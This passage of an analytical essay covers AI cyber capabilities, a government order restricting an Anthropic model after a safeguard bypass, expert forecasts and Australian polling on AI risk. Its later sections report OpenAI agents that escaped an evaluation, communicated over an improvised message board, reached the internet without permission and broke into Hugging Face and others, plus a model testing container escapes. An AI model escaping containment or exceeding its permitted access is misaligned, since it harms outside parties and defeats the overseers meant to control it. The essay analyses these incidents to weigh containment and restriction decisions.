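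A mistake about capability does not explain why the order applied to foreigners, since an American criminal with a jailbroken model is as dangerous as a foreign criminal with one. The first organisations to get access back were also American, and they got Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone. This suggests that officials cared about who used the technology as well as what it could do. But the order may have targeted foreigners partly because the law available to officials was export control, which exists to keep technology from foreigners. Security reasons could also explain why those organisations got access first, since they were vetted defenders.

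A grudge against one company is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. The official's complaint about hours of begging suggests another motive, that the government wanted Anthropic to cooperate. The controls ended after Anthropic had presented its test results, fixed the bypass and promised closer cooperation, so the timing does not show which of these mattered most.

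### How long an assumption lasts

While the controls were in force, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, warns that the most advanced models will probably exceed what industry expects, and that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". It urges organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach. The agencies admit that none of this advice is new, but they want managers to act on it sooner.

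Some official estimates have quickly become outdated. When the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, the implied yearly growth rose from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a one-time jump. A company that reviews its security every January would face attackers several times more capable by December.

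In late August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports more than 100 signatories. The signatories wrote that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They asked organisations to treat security as urgently as a live incident, and governments to pay for the defence of services that cannot afford it. They also wanted hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable AI and practical help using it.

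Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and would profit if the world took their advice. The letter gives no date for when the window closes and no measure of "far more widespread", so its forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Its recommendations are sensible even if the forecast is too gloomy, because most of the weaknesses it lists, such as unpatched software and weak passwords, already let ordinary criminals in.

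The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order to Anthropic. The order did not count toward the forecast because the question concerned initial releases and Fable 5 was already public. A reader who sees only the forecast might mistakenly think that experts had been proved wrong within 48 hours, or that governments had done nothing. The institute was still watching the case of GPT-5.6, which would depend largely on whether a request to a company counts as a restriction.

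Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. They also cited powers that the EU would gain in August 2026 under its AI Act. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments would not need to act if companies held back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether anyone may publish it. A forecaster who gives a late date may therefore still expect very dangerous models, if she also expects companies to be very careful about releasing them.

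### "4,000 times" riskier than flying

Voters can push governments towards restriction whatever experts believe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, of whom 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, which suggests that respondents were demanding this level of safety rather than predicting it.

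Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argues that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches five crashes a day with about 330 people on each plane.

The article doesn't show how the 4,000 was calculated, but it reports that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Converting this into deaths per year requires assuming how many people a catastrophe would kill. The table uses an assumed world population of 8 billion and spreads the expected deaths over 75 years.

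| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Share of humanity killed | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One-tenth | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| 12% | One-tenth | 1.3 million | 8,500 |
| 2% | Everyone | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| 12% | Everyone | 12.8 million | 85,000 |

The figure of 4,000 is within this range, but so are numbers a third as large and 20 times as large. LEAP's experts gave similar chances of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The claim that AI falls far short of aviation's standard is much more reliable than the exact multiple. Even if the experts' estimates were 100 times too high, the multiple would still be 40.

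The image of daily plane crashes is still misleading. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but AI is not killing 600,000 people a year. That figure averages a small chance of an enormous disaster over most of a century, and most likely no such disaster will happen. The aviation figure is based on deaths counted over many years of flights, whereas the AI figure is based on forecasts of an unprecedented event, so people who distrust those forecasts have no reason to accept the comparison.

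Other questions in the survey are more useful because they specified the risk people should assume. 80% favoured a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most also supported delays of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. These answers measure how people weigh a danger when they are told its size, so someone who expects slow AI progress can give the same answers as someone who expects rapid progress.

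The public may therefore not oppose restrictions even if it estimates p to be low. People may also set C low because they do not expect to lose much if AI arrives later. Opinion was much more evenly divided on the question that named benefits they could lose, such as progress on climate change and longer lives. But none of the options mentioned a hospital that gets hacked because its security staff could not use the best model.

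### Confidence in a closed box

Beliefs about capability also affect how carefully people confine an AI system while they test it. In the informal "AI-box" experiments of the early 2000s, one person played a confined AI, and some participants who had felt certain they would never release it agreed to do so. These results count against the old and natural assumption that an isolated AI would be easy to contain because it could only talk and its keepers could always refuse.

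Modern AI agents are rarely that isolated. A test of hacking or programming is realistic only if the model can run code, install software and reach other computers, and each of these gives it a possible way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and a user's account on another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation.

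OpenAI noticed early signs of trouble about a month before 27 June, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that some agents had accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

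So the monitoring worked, but the people who read its alert underestimated how serious it was. This is easier to see in hindsight. Axios does not report how many similar alerts had proved harmless, and a team that stops work at every alert will get little done. Even so, the decision rule favours stopping. Suppose that halting a test for a day costs $50,000, that an escape would do $10 million in damage, and that halting would prevent 90% of it. Halting is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.6%, so a staff member who was 99% sure the alert was harmless would still be right to stop the test.

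Repeated testing makes overconfidence worse. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of escaping during a test, a single test will almost certainly end without an escape, but the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 independent tests is 63%. AI companies run huge numbers of tests, and thousands without an escape can persuade staff that their precautions are stronger than they are.

Containment also depends on software, which these models are good at attacking. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview in containers, isolated environments with no internet connection. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different customers' work apart on the same computer, but could not use the flaw to break out. A later model might succeed. Opus 4.6 had almost never managed to exploit flaws either, and its successor did so routinely a month later. Any judgment that a container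 is secure applies to the models its builders had in mind, and somebody has to check it again for the next one.

### Acting late and restricting too much

The harm from acting late depends on how a company has released its model. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents, so it could cut off all its customers within hours of the June order. Nobody can do that with a model that people have downloaded. A company that is unsure about a model's abilities has good reason to host it first, because it can withdraw access if its estimate of p turns out too low, although attackers will keep any flaws they have already found.

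Restricting too much also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter to the Trump administration from security researchers and executives, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos and including some at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the June order hurt defenders more than attackers, because other leading models had the same weakness that Amazon had found in Fable 5. Attackers could use another model, while defenders who had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it over a weekend.

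When a restriction stops defenders from preventing damage, that damage should be counted in C, the cost of the restriction. In the earlier example, a person who put p at 30% expected a restriction to prevent $1.5 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion. If it also stopped defenders from preventing $800 million of other damage, the cost would rise to $1.8 billion and she should release the model. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about release if only one of them counts the damage that defenders would have prevented.

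Selective access is meant to keep C down by restricting attackers and not defenders, but it is hard to do at the scale needed. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools. In June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it. Adding more increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% a year with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. In October, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the tier that fits their work.

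Access alone also does not make anything safer. According to Anthropic, by June the slow part was checking flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed, rather than finding them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as happened with fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it random data. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. A temporary restriction can help defenders through the transition only if they use the time to install fixes. A six-month delay has drawbacks, and it protects nobody at a hospital that installs no fixes in that time.

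The industry has also lacked an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own problem look minor, but that criterion is the right one to consider because restricting a model doesn't stop people from getting the same help elsewhere.

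Better evidence can be very valuable when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose an official thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Her average estimate is 20%, exactly the threshold, so releasing and restricting the model look equally good. If a test could show which figure was right, she would release the model at 10% and restrict it at 30%. Restricting at 30% gains $500 million over releasing, and that case has a 50% chance, so the test is worth up to $250 million. A pause of a few weeks to run it could easily cost less.

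She would need someone who could run the test and whom she could believe. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports that national security practitioners worry that the US government's dependence on the industry's expertise could let companies shape their own regulation. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models so they can test the models and the safeguards before release. It will also supply technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, which will help them test the models properly but leaves them relying partly on the company whose claims they are checking.
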